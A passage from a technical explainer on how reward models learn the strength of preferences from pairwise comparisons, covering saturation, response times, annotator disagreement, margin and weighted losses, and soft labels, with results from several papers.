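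Wu nearly destroyed the reward signal by swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, but swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. People are likely to be least sure of their choice when the gap is narrow, so real labeling errors may do more damage than random ones.

Some developers introduce a similar effect deliberately. Label smoothing trains the model as if a small share α of the labels were wrong, to keep it from becoming overconfident. In the version that Xie and colleagues tested, α is 0.1 and the gradient for a pair is proportional to σ(Δ) − 0.9. The gradient is zero when the gap Δ is 2.2, and training narrows any wider gap. If annotators always reject both an answer with a typo and an answer that recommends a fatal dose, both have the same target score, 2.2 below the alternative.

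## How much about the strength of a preference can comparisons reveal?

Saturation makes it hard to measure a wide reward gap by comparing a single pair of answers, but adding up a chain of narrower gaps takes far fewer comparisons. Suppose five fever answers recommend increasing doses of paracetamol, from the right dose to the hourly adult dose. If annotators prefer the lower dose in each neighbouring pair 90% of the time, each gap is log 9, or about 2.2. The four gaps add up to 8.8, or odds of 9⁴ (6,561) to 1.

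The standard error of log odds estimated from n labels is 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 100 labels for each of the four steps, the total gap has a standard error of about 0.67. Comparing the first answer directly with the last would take roughly 14,800 labels for the same precision, because annotators would pick the overdose only about once in 6,562 comparisons.

This only works if the odds multiply. A developer can check by asking annotators to compare answers two steps apart. The annotators should prefer the lower dose at odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. If they prefer it only 95% of the time, two such gaps add up to 5.9 instead of 8.8, so the measured distance depends on which pairs the developer chose.

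### Distances from one label per pair

Most datasets have only one label per pair, but a smooth network can pool the labels of similar pairs. If 100 different pairs each contrast a right dose with a slightly excessive one, and annotators choose the right dose in 90 of them, the network may learn a reward gap of about 2.2 for each pair.

Comparisons can also reveal how far apart rewards are when annotators never disagree. If they prefer an answer with the right dose and five typos to a flawless answer with the wrong dose, the wrong dose must lower the reward more than five typos do. This assumes that the reward is roughly a sum of penalties for separate faults, and that annotators see answers that trade one fault against another.

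The evidence that reward models learn distances in practice is mixed. Meta found in 2023 that Llama 2-Chat's reward scores rose with people's ratings from 1 to 7, but Meta's training loss also used annotators' ratings of how much better the preferred answer was, so the result doesn't show what a model can learn from comparisons alone. The scores could also rise with the ratings and still have the wrong spacing.

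*ResponseRank* offers a cleaner test, using simulated items with known true values. It introduces the Pearson distance correlation, which measures how closely the absolute difference in true value correlates with the absolute difference in learned reward across many random pairs of items. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't affect the result. A value of 1 means that learned distances increase linearly with true ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

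The researchers trained small networks on 50 comparisons each and repeated each test 100 times. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training reached average correlations of 0.50 to 0.53. In one test, the correlation was 0.53 even though the simulated annotators always chose the better item, which left no disagreement to learn from. The distance information in that test must have come from the pattern of choices across items and the smoothness of the network.

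However, a correlation above zero is only weak evidence that a reward model gets the distances right. Suppose the true values of the good fever answer, the cold bath and the hourly dose are 0, −1 and −10, and a reward model scores them 0, −1 and −2. Over the three pairs, the distance correlation is 0.59, higher than in any of the Bradley–Terry tests. Yet the model puts the hourly dose only twice as far below the good answer as the cold bath, when it should be ten times as far.

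### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, according to psychology and neuroscience research cited in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), but fast and slow choices produce the same label. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of this effect. Evidence for one answer or the other accumulates with random fluctuations, at an average rate equal to the reward gap Δ, until it reaches a boundary at +½ or −½, which determines the choice.

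With these boundaries, the probability p of choosing the better answer is exactly σ(Δ), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The average decision time is

average time = (2p − 1) / (2Δ)

so dividing 2p − 1 by the average time gives 2Δ. Unlike the choice probability, this ratio doesn't flatten out at large gaps. Doubling the gap from 4.6 to 9.2 raises the choice probability only from 99% to 99.99%, but halves the average decision time, from 0.107 to 0.054 in the model's units.

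Data from a perceptual task support the idea. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses 31,854 choices by 25 people, who had to pick which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the differences were largest.

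Annotators of chatbot answers also spend time reading, and some people are simply faster than others. The method in *ResponseRank* therefore uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator:

1. Sort the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest.
2. Add an imaginary comparison with a fixed gap of 0 at the end.
3. Train the reward model to make this ranking probable.

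The probability of a ranking is a product with one factor for each place. Each factor is e^Δ for the comparison in that place, divided by the sum of e^Δ over all the comparisons not yet placed, including the imaginary one. Suppose the faster of two comparisons has a gap of 3 and the slower one a gap of 1. The ranking then has a probability of

e³/(e³ + e¹ + 1) × e¹/(e¹ + 1) ≈ 0.62

If the gaps were the other way round, the probability would be 0.11, so training favours wider gaps for faster choices. When the group contains a single comparison, the formula reduces to σ(Δ), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

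In the simulations, response times improved the distance correlation for all three kinds of annotator:

| Simulated annotators | Bradley–Terry | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| Always chose the better item | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Chose with Bradley–Terry noise | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Followed a drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The method also matched the baseline's accuracy on held-out choices using 61–83% of the data. When the researchers shuffled the response times, the distance correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.27, well below the baseline, so uninformative response times can make the method perform worse than the baseline.

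This happened with real response times too. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair, and tested it on RewardBench 2. Ordinary training scored 52.6%, and ranking comparisons by response time scored 47.2%, about the same as ranking them at random. The annotators were also writing justifications and filling in other ratings, which probably obscured how long they took to choose.

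Ranking comparisons by how strongly the four annotators agreed raised the RewardBench 2 score to 55.6%, and matched the baseline with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, while the baseline trained on one, so some of the gain may have come from the extra labels. RewardBench 2 mainly tests whether a model picks the right answer, and nobody knows the true distances between real answers, so the experiment can't show whether the learned distances improved.

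### What else disagreement can mean

Annotators can disagree because two answers are about equally good or because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that over 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators significantly preferred opposite answers. If half the annotators strongly prefer a short answer and half strongly prefer a long one, the best-fitting reward gap is 0, even though none of them thinks the answers are equally good.

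The way developers assemble a dataset can also affect the gaps. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if a developer draws the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt independently, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly, with rewards of

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) )

where p₊ and p₋ are an answer's frequencies among preferred and rejected answers. Suppose one language model writes the preferred answers and a weaker one writes the rejected ones. If a particular overdose and a particular typo-ridden answer are each 100 times as common among the rejected answers, both get a reward of −4.6. The gap then measures how much the two models' habits differ, and no annotator's strength of feeling comes into it.

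In the model from *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, annotators have limited attention, so an even split can mean either that two answers are equally good or that the annotators missed the difference.

When annotators' attention varies between pairs, the fitted rewards can rank answers wrongly even if most labels favor the better answer in every pair. Suppose the good fever answer, the mediocre one and the cold-bath answer have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer the good answer to the mediocre one 60% of the time and the mediocre answer to the cold-bath one 88% of the time. But the good and cold-bath answers are both long, so annotators compare them carelessly and prefer the good one only 60% of the time. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.0, 1.1 and 0, so the mediocre answer ranks first.

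A developer could detect this problem because the log odds are inconsistent. They should add up to zero around the loop from the good answer to the mediocre one, then to the cold bath, and back to the good answer. The paper proves that some set of rewards fits the choice probabilities exactly if and only if this holds for every such loop.

In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, the inconsistency was real but small. Across 15,001 votes on 32 models, loops accounted for 4.2% of the weighted variation in log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Pooling votes from different people and prompts could also have caused the inconsistency, so it isn't specific evidence of limited attention.

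Some distortions cannot be detected this way. If annotators favour answers in a familiar format by the same amount in every comparison, the effect is the same as adding extra reward for that format. All the loops still add up to zero and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but the reward combines quality with familiarity.

### A limit on rankings

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how much a developer could achieve with unlimited, error-free comparisons. They treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, such as "answer directly" or "check every step". Training only changes which strategy the model uses for which prompts. Because there are far more prompts than strategies or internal representations, training can't give every prompt its ideal strategy.

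Suppose one strategy has to handle three prompts. The numbers below are one version of an example that they give, and show how useful each strategy's answers are:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C has the highest total value, but A wins four comparisons, while C wins three and B wins two. Zhao and colleagues note that standard RLHF is equivalent to counting wins when the model can't distinguish the prompts, so it would choose A. No other algorithm can reliably avoid this mistake using only these comparisons, because the same rankings can occur when A is the right choice. For example, if C's values were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, every ranking would stay the same, but C's total would be 0.9 and A would be the best strategy.

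Their theorem generalises the example. For any starting model and any training algorithm that uses only rankings, some set of values makes the best achievable model better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if each prompt's values add up to 1. The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how far ordinary training falls short of the best achievable model.

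Zhao and colleagues argue that cautious strategies are especially likely to lose out because they are slightly worse on most prompts and much better on a few. On 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between two correct answers, one of which included backtracking to check for mistakes. It usually chose the answer without backtracking. Because both answers were correct, the test excluded cases where backtracking would have helped, but an annotator sees the same kind of comparison when both strategies succeed.

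Noise in the choices can remove the limit. Suppose, as the standard Bradley–Terry model does, that the probability of each choice is the sigmoid of the difference in usefulness. Annotators would then choose A over C only 52% of the time on the first prompt, but C over A 71% of the time on the third. With enough labels, a developer could work out that C is better overall. Earlier positive results for RLHF depend on this assumption about noise.

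The limit returns under a different kind of noise, in which annotators choose each answer with probability proportional to its usefulness. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 then produce the same 90% preference as 0.009 and 0.001, so multiplying the usefulness of every answer to one prompt by 100 changes no choice probability. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under this noise, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies. This choice rule is also a Bradley–Terry model, but the learned reward is the logarithm of usefulness instead of usefulness itself.

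Comparisons can reveal the strength of a preference if a given difference in value produces the same odds for every prompt and annotator, and if enough labels or sound generalisation connect the answers. These conditions are most plausible for answers of similar quality to similar questions, and least plausible when the stakes differ, because comparisons within each prompt can't show how much more a question about a fever matters than a request for an egg recipe.

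Adding a few direct value judgements to the comparisons can help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that uses such judgements to keep the worst-case loss below a constant factor. The number of judgements required grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. In practice, raters might flag especially poor answers or record how large an improvement is.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

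Whitfill and Slocum collected judgements of this kind by asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one. Unlike scores on most rating scales, dollar amounts can be added, so an improvement worth $5 should be worth as much as five improvements worth $1 each. Five labelers gave hypothetical payments for more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that stating a price made each comparison take about 6–10% longer.

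To put the labelers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's values by their standard deviation. They then trained the reward gap Δ to match the stated value w by minimising (Δ − w)². They applied the same idea to DPO and called the result cardinal DPO.

In the most direct test, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Ordinary DPO favoured the preferred model in 83.3% of 401 cases, and cardinal DPO did so in 90.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%. Knowing the strength of each preference clearly helped, but choices alone were usually enough to identify the preferred model.

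The difference was also visible when they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the stated values:

| Share of test pairs in which the trained model favoured the preferred answer | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Cardinal DPO got hardly any more pairs right overall but, as intended, it gave up some accuracy on matters of style to do better on the pairs that labelers valued most.

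Two other findings are weaker evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. On held-out pairs, cardinal DPO's squared error in predicting the stated values was 55.9% lower than ordinary DPO's, but only cardinal DPO had trained on those values. Whitfill and Slocum also found that the values were more concentrated around the middle than a logistic distribution. But the Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in judging a given pair, and assumes nothing about how gaps vary across pairs.

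A high stated value doesn't necessarily mean the rejected answer was harmful. In one example with a stated value of 6.34, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", which was useless but harmless.

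## What does a margin based on rating strength do to the reward model?

A short rating scale is a simpler way to record preference strength than a price. After choosing an answer, the annotator also says whether it is, for example, "slightly better" or "significantly better" than the other. The developer assigns each rating a number, the rating margin m, and subtracts it from the reward gap inside the loss:

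loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

Suppose an annotator rates the good fever answer significantly better than the hourly dose, and that rating has a margin of 3. At a reward gap of 3, the ordinary loss is 0.05. With the margin, it is 0.69, the same as the ordinary loss for two answers with equal rewards. The margin has the same effect on the loss as raising the rejected answer's reward by 3.

### Where the gradient fades

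The derivative of the new loss is

d loss / dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ − m))

This is the ordinary gradient curve moved m units to the right:

| Gap | Size of the gradient, m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0067 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

With a margin, the sigmoid still saturates, but at a wider reward gap. If training moves the gap directly and the labels never conflict, a margin of 3 cuts the time to reach a gap of 6 from 408 units to 26. After 408 units, the gap is about 9 with the margin and 6 without it, so the margin has widened the gap by roughly its own size.

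### The best gap when labels conflict

The same is true of the best-fitting gap when some labels are wrong. Suppose a share ε of the labels for a pair name the wrong answer, and every label has the same margin m. The average loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ − m) − ε log σ(−Δ − m)

The margin has a minus sign in both terms because the loss subtracts it from the winner's lead, whichever answer the annotator chose. At the minimum, the two kinds of label pull equally hard:

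(1 − ε) σ(m − Δ) = ε σ(Δ + m)

Writing k for e^−m and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation in e^Δ:

εk e^(2Δ) − (1 − 2ε) e^Δ − (1 − ε)k = 0

Its positive solution is

e^Δ = [ (1 − 2ε) + √( (1 − 2ε)² + 4ε(1 − ε)k² ) ] / (2εk)

If 5% of labels are wrong, the reward gap that minimizes the expected loss is 2.94 without a margin, 3.90 with a margin of 1 and 5.89 with a margin of 3. For large margins, this gap is approximately m + log((1 − 2ε)/ε), where m is the margin and ε is the fraction of wrong labels.

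The margin lets the reward model distinguish pairs in which annotators prefer one answer at the same rate but with different strength. Suppose 99% of annotators reject an answer with a typo in one pair and the hourly dose in another. The ordinary loss is lowest at a reward gap of 4.6 for both pairs. If annotators rate the preferred answer "slightly better" in the first pair (m = 1) and "significantly better" in the second (m = 3), the best gaps become 5.6 and 7.6.

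The drawback is that the reward gap no longer equals the log odds of the annotators' choice. With 5% wrong labels and a margin of 3, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 5.89. Putting that gap into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a predicted agreement of 99.7%, but the true figure is 95%.

### No ceiling and no zero point

The margin widens the gap for strongly rated pairs, but it doesn't limit the gap for weakly rated ones. Suppose 99.9% of annotators reject the answer with the typo but rate the other answer only slightly better. The best gap for that pair rises to 7.9, wider than the 7.6 for the hourly dose. If nobody chooses the answer with the typo, the best gap is infinite, as it would be without a margin.

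The loss is also still shift-invariant, because it depends on the rewards only through Δ. If an annotator rates the cold bath significantly better than the hourly dose, the margin pushes their rewards further apart, but both could still be higher than the reward for a good egg recipe.

With a margin of 100 on every pair, the gradient stays near 1 until the gap approaches 100. This delays saturation, but it means that training pushes as hard on a pair that the model already orders correctly by 20 points as on a pair in the wrong order. The best gap also becomes almost independent of how many annotators agree. It is 104.6 for a pair on which 99% agree and 96.8 for one on which 51% agree, compared with 4.6 and 0.04 under the ordinary loss.

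### Llama 2's four ratings

Meta tested moderate margins in 2023 for Llama 2-Chat. Its annotators had to choose one of two answers and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a category that also covered "unsure"). Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness reward model without margins, with small margins and with large ones, and measured how often each version put test pairs in the right order:

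| Rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The small margins improved accuracy on the most strongly rated pairs by 1.3 percentage points and raised the overall average half a point above the baseline. Tripling the margins added another 0.3 points on the most strongly rated pairs but lowered accuracy on the closest pairs by 0.7 points, so the overall average fell slightly. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of its 14 weekly batches of annotations. If the test used all 14,000, each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, although the differences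 between models are more reliable than that because the models were compared on the same pairs.

The ablation covers only the helpfulness model. The margins are mainly meant to change the distances between rewards, and the ablation's accuracy figures don't measure those distances.

In Meta's histograms, scores from reward models trained with a margin split into two humps, more sharply with the larger margin. One plausible reason is that the margin keeps pushing the scores of preferred and rejected answers apart after the ordinary loss would have nearly stopped doing so, which leaves fewer scores in between. A reward model that had learned finer degrees of quality might spread its scores more evenly.

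The split in the scores matters for reinforcement learning. With β = 1, widening the reward gap between two answers by 3 lowers the worse answer's odds relative to the better one by a further factor of 20 under the best policy. Meta whitened the rewards, which would cancel a uniform stretching of the scores but not a change from one hump to two. Touvron and colleagues warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes, and suggested more work on calibrating rewards.

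The ratings probably also added less new information than they seem to. Annotators agreed more often on pairs that they rated far apart, so their choices already reflected part of what the ratings measured. As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators rated fewer pairs "significantly better" and many more "negligibly better or unsure". The lowest rating has a margin of 0, so the ordinary loss applied to a growing share of the data.

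The margin loss has not become the standard way to train a reward model. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook lists it among the variants.

### Margins supplied by other models

Many preference datasets record only choices, and going back to have people rate every pair is expensive. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 sort pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset into four categories of preference strength, much like Meta's. Training with margins based on these categories raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had labelled and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's own test set.

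A later test gave mixed results. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, asked GPT-4o for the margins and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 80,000 pairs. With the margins, the model's average accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.2% on RewardBench but fell from 66.8% to 66.2% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Both changes are about as small as Meta's.

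Reward models can also supply the margins. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten ordinary reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and used a pair's average reward gap across the ten as its margin. For example, when a user asked for a singer's home address, the average gap between a refusal and an answer that gave an address was 9.2.

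For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, which means that the ten models on average gave a higher score to the answer the annotator had rejected. Many of these labels were probably wrong. In a validation set, GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. If the developer uses the negative averages as margins, such labels have almost no effect on training. A margin of −5.9, the value for one of the paper's examples, reduces the gradient at a gap of 0 from 0.5 to 0.003.

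Wang and colleagues found that adding these margins to all the data improved accuracy on held-out pairs. The improvement was minor on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, because those gaps were already wide. The margins didn't stop overfitting. Accuracy on the original validation set peaked after about 4,500 steps and then declined, and it fluctuated on the sets that GPT-4 had relabelled or filtered. When they used the reward model for PPO without a KL penalty, the policy moved rapidly away from the reference model late in training, as it did with an ordinary reward model. Training became more stable when they also reversed the labels that the ten models' scores contradicted.

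These margins come from models trained with the ordinary loss, so they use the same measure of strength, which can place an answer with a typo and an answer that recommends an overdose equally far below a good one.

*ChARM* derives its own margin from a different signal. The reward model keeps the layer that lets it write text, and the margin is

m = log P(preferred answer) − log P(rejected answer)

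where P is the probability that the model itself would write the answer. Fang and colleagues treat this as the model's confidence that the label is right. They designed it for chatbots that play fictional characters, and tested whether the reward model agreed with people about which answer better fitted what the character should know:

| Training method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 56.5% |
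| With the margin | 65.0% |
| With the margin and a term that preserves the model's writing ability | 68.6% |
| With both, plus automatically selected and rewritten data | 69.4% |

The margin accounts for 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained. On general tasks, the margin and the writing term together raised accuracy from 87.4% to 90.5% on RewardBench and from 66.8% to 68.1% on JudgeBench. These results were better than those with GPT-4o's margins. Most of the improvement on RewardBench came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 6.8 points, compared with 1.6 points on safety.

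The probability of a text is also a poor measure of harm. An answer that gives a safe dose and one that gives a fatal dose might differ by a single digit, and a language model could assign the two answers almost the same probability. The margin would then be close to 0.

### Larger margins for harder pairs

Some methods instead use the margin to widen the reward gap most between answers the reward model has trouble telling apart, rather than between answers where one is much better.

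Qin and colleagues' automatic method uses the average reward gap of each training batch as the margin, and applies it only to pairs whose own gap is below that average. They tested five reward models, with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, on six datasets, and accuracy improved in all 30 cases. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for the smallest model on HH, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained between 0.15 and 0.72 points. These margins contain no information about preference strength, because every pair below the average in a batch gets the same one.

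*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calculates a separate margin for every pair. It assigns a cost to matching each preferred answer in a batch with each rejected answer. The cost is higher if the network represents the two texts similarly, and if the reward model gives a high probability to the wrong choice. An algorithm called optimal transport then spreads the matches over the batch to keep the total cost low, and the costs of an answer's matches determine its margin. Two nearly identical answers therefore tend to get a large margin, just as they get a large weight in NormBT, whether they differ in a crucial digit or only in a comma.

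Li and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with a fixed margin of 1 for every pair. The reward models had 2 billion parameters and trained on 40,000 pairs:

| RewardBench accuracy | Ordinary loss | Fixed margin of 1 | APLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 59.9% | 56.8% | 80.8% |
| Reasoning | 64.8% | 72.7% | 72.2% |
| Average over four categories | 64.5% | 66.1% | 74.1% |

The fixed margin improved reasoning but worsened safety, so moving the point of saturation outward doesn't improve every kind of judgement. APLOT's gain on safety is striking, but Li and colleagues took the figures for the other two methods from an earlier paper, so some of the difference may come from how the two teams trained their models.

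The advantage was much smaller for a stronger model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that Li and colleagues trained with APLOT on a better dataset averaged 92.1% on RewardBench, while two published models of the same size that did not use APLOT scored 91.8% and 92.5%. Training the second one further with APLOT raised its score to 94.4%, but the comparison doesn't include the same amount of further training with the ordinary loss.

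### Asking which preference is stronger

Annotators may use a rating scale differently even when they agree on which answer is better, so one person's "significantly better" could be another's "better". Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid the scale by asking for another comparison. The annotator sees two pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and says in which pair the preference is stronger. The loss for the stronger pair is

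−log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

The weaker pair's reward gap, Δ_weak, serves as the margin for the stronger pair. Training treats Δ_weak as a fixed number, because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also cap the margin, since the loss could otherwise explode, and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

Comparisons of this kind can reveal distances that ordinary choices don't. If annotators say that the step from the cold bath to the hourly dose is larger than the step from the good answer to the cold bath, then the hourly dose must score more than twice as far below the good answer as the cold bath does. The two pairs can also come from different prompts. An annotator could say, for example, that the choice between two fever answers matters more than the choice between two egg recipes. Such a judgment relates the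 sizes of the reward gaps across prompts, but not the rewards themselves.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea with DPO rather than a separate reward model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on UltraFeedback, in which language models had scored every answer. They treated the difference between two answers' scores as the true strength of the preference, and used it to determine which of two preferences was stronger. They paired preferences either at random, which made strong preferences appear more often as the stronger of the two, or so that every preference was the stronger one equally often.

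| Margin | Correlation of learned gaps with true ones | Test pairs in the right order | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 0.29 | 71.2% | |
| Fixed at 1 | 0.29 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Score difference | 0.34 | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Weaker pair's gap, random draw | 0.36 | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Weaker pair's gap, equal appearances | 0.24 | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The fixed margin left the correlation unchanged, which makes sense because it treats every pair alike. Margins that reflected preference strength improved the correlation only modestly, even when they equaled the true score differences.

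The version with equal appearances ordered far more test pairs correctly than any other, but its gaps matched the true ones worst. It did better on pairs with slight differences and worse on pairs with large ones, so choosing by accuracy alone would favor the model that made more mistakes where the answers differed most. The equal-appearances version's answers also won less often than those of the random-draw version, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same dataset. That judge agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of prompts.

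On RewardBench's safety questions, ordinary DPO scored 71.5%, score-based margins 75.7% and the random-draw version 81.9%. These gains disappeared in a second experiment closer to real annotation, with 5,000 preferences and GPT-4.1-mini labelling which of two preferences was stronger. Ordinary DPO then scored 64.1% on safety, score-based margins 63.7% and the random-draw version 62.5%. Score-based margins also reduced the correlation with the true gaps from 0.12 to 0.10, while the random-draw version raised it to 0.14. The random-draw version still had the highest win rate against ordinary DPO in the judge's comparisons, at 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for score-based margins.

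## Do other ways of using ratings work better than a margin?

Margins have brought only small and inconsistent gains in accuracy, so developers have tried other ways to use the same ratings. They can multiply a pair's loss by its rating, turn the rating into a target probability, or train the model to predict the rating.

### Multiplying the loss

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced the scaled Bradley–Terry loss:

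loss = −w log σ(Δ)

The weight w is 1 if annotators rated the preferred answer slightly better, 2 if better and 3 if much better. Giving a pair a weight of 3 has the same effect on the total loss as including the pair three times in the training data.

The weight doesn't change the best gap for a pair considered on its own. If 99% of annotators prefer the good fever answer to the hourly dose, and every label has a weight of 3, the average loss triples at every gap and the minimum stays at a gap of 4.6. If no annotator disagrees, there is still no finite best gap. The best gap changes only if labels for the same pair have different weights. Suppose 80% of annotators rate one answer much better (weight 3) and 20% rate the other slightly better (weight 1). The best gap is then log((0.8 × 3)/(0.2 × 1)), about 2.5, instead of log 4, about 1.4. Wang and colleagues merged the annotators' ratings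 into one per pair, so this didn't arise in their data.

A weight also does less than a margin about saturation:

| Gap | Size of the gradient, ordinary loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.047 | 0.0074 |

The weight acts mostly on pairs in the wrong order, while the margin acts mostly on pairs already in the right order. If training moves the gap directly and the labels never conflict, the scaled loss reaches a gap of 7.1 and the loss with a margin of 3 reaches about 9 in the time the ordinary loss takes to reach 6.

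Weights matter most when the network can't fit every pair. Suppose a small reward model can detect whether an answer about fever states an exact dose, but not whether the dose is right. In 60 training pairs, the answer with a dose is slightly better than the one without. In another 40, the dose is dangerously wrong and the answer without one is much better. The ordinary loss is lowest when stating a dose adds log(60/40), or about 0.4, to the reward. If the slight preferences get a weight of 1 and the strong ones a weight of 3, the two groups count for 60 and 120, and stating a dose lowers the reward by about 0.7. The scaled loss gives up some accuracy on slight preferences to get more of the strong ones right.

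People often call these weights margins, which causes confusion because a weight, unlike a margin, doesn't change the best reward gap for a pair. In 2024 INF released INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4o had rated the strength of about 80,000 preferences as 1, 2 or 3. INF changed these ratings to weights of 1, 3 and 10 and multiplied each pair's loss by its weight. INF reports that the wider spread improved performance but doesn't say by how much. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes these weights as a margin.

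That paper also compared the weighted loss with the ordinary one on role-playing answers. The weights raised the average of four accuracy measures from 63.5% to 64.2%, and from 66.3% to 67.9% when the training data also included general conversations.

### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the annotator's choice with a probability q that the preferred answer is better:

loss = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

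This has the same form as the average loss for a pair on which a share q of annotators agree, so the best gap is log(q/(1 − q)). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trace this use of ratings to a 2024 report on Apple's language models. They give the following probabilities as an example:

| Rating | Soft label | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
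| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Training toward the target widens a reward gap that is below it and narrows one that is above it. If everyone notices a typo but rates it as negligible, the gap settles at 0.62. The margin loss doesn't limit how large the gap can grow. Label smoothing does, but its limit is the same for every pair.

The ceiling also applies to the worst answers. With β = 1, a gap of 2.94 divides the relative odds of the rejected answer by only 19. If 5% of the "significantly better" labels name the wrong answer, the best gap falls to 2.25, compared with 5.89 for a margin of 3.

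A developer could raise the target to 6.9 by choosing a label of 0.999 instead of 0.95, but would need some reason for the choice. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose giving the numbers a definite meaning by telling annotators, for example, that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. On their five-level scale, plain "better" has a label of 1, so the best gap for that rating has no upper limit.

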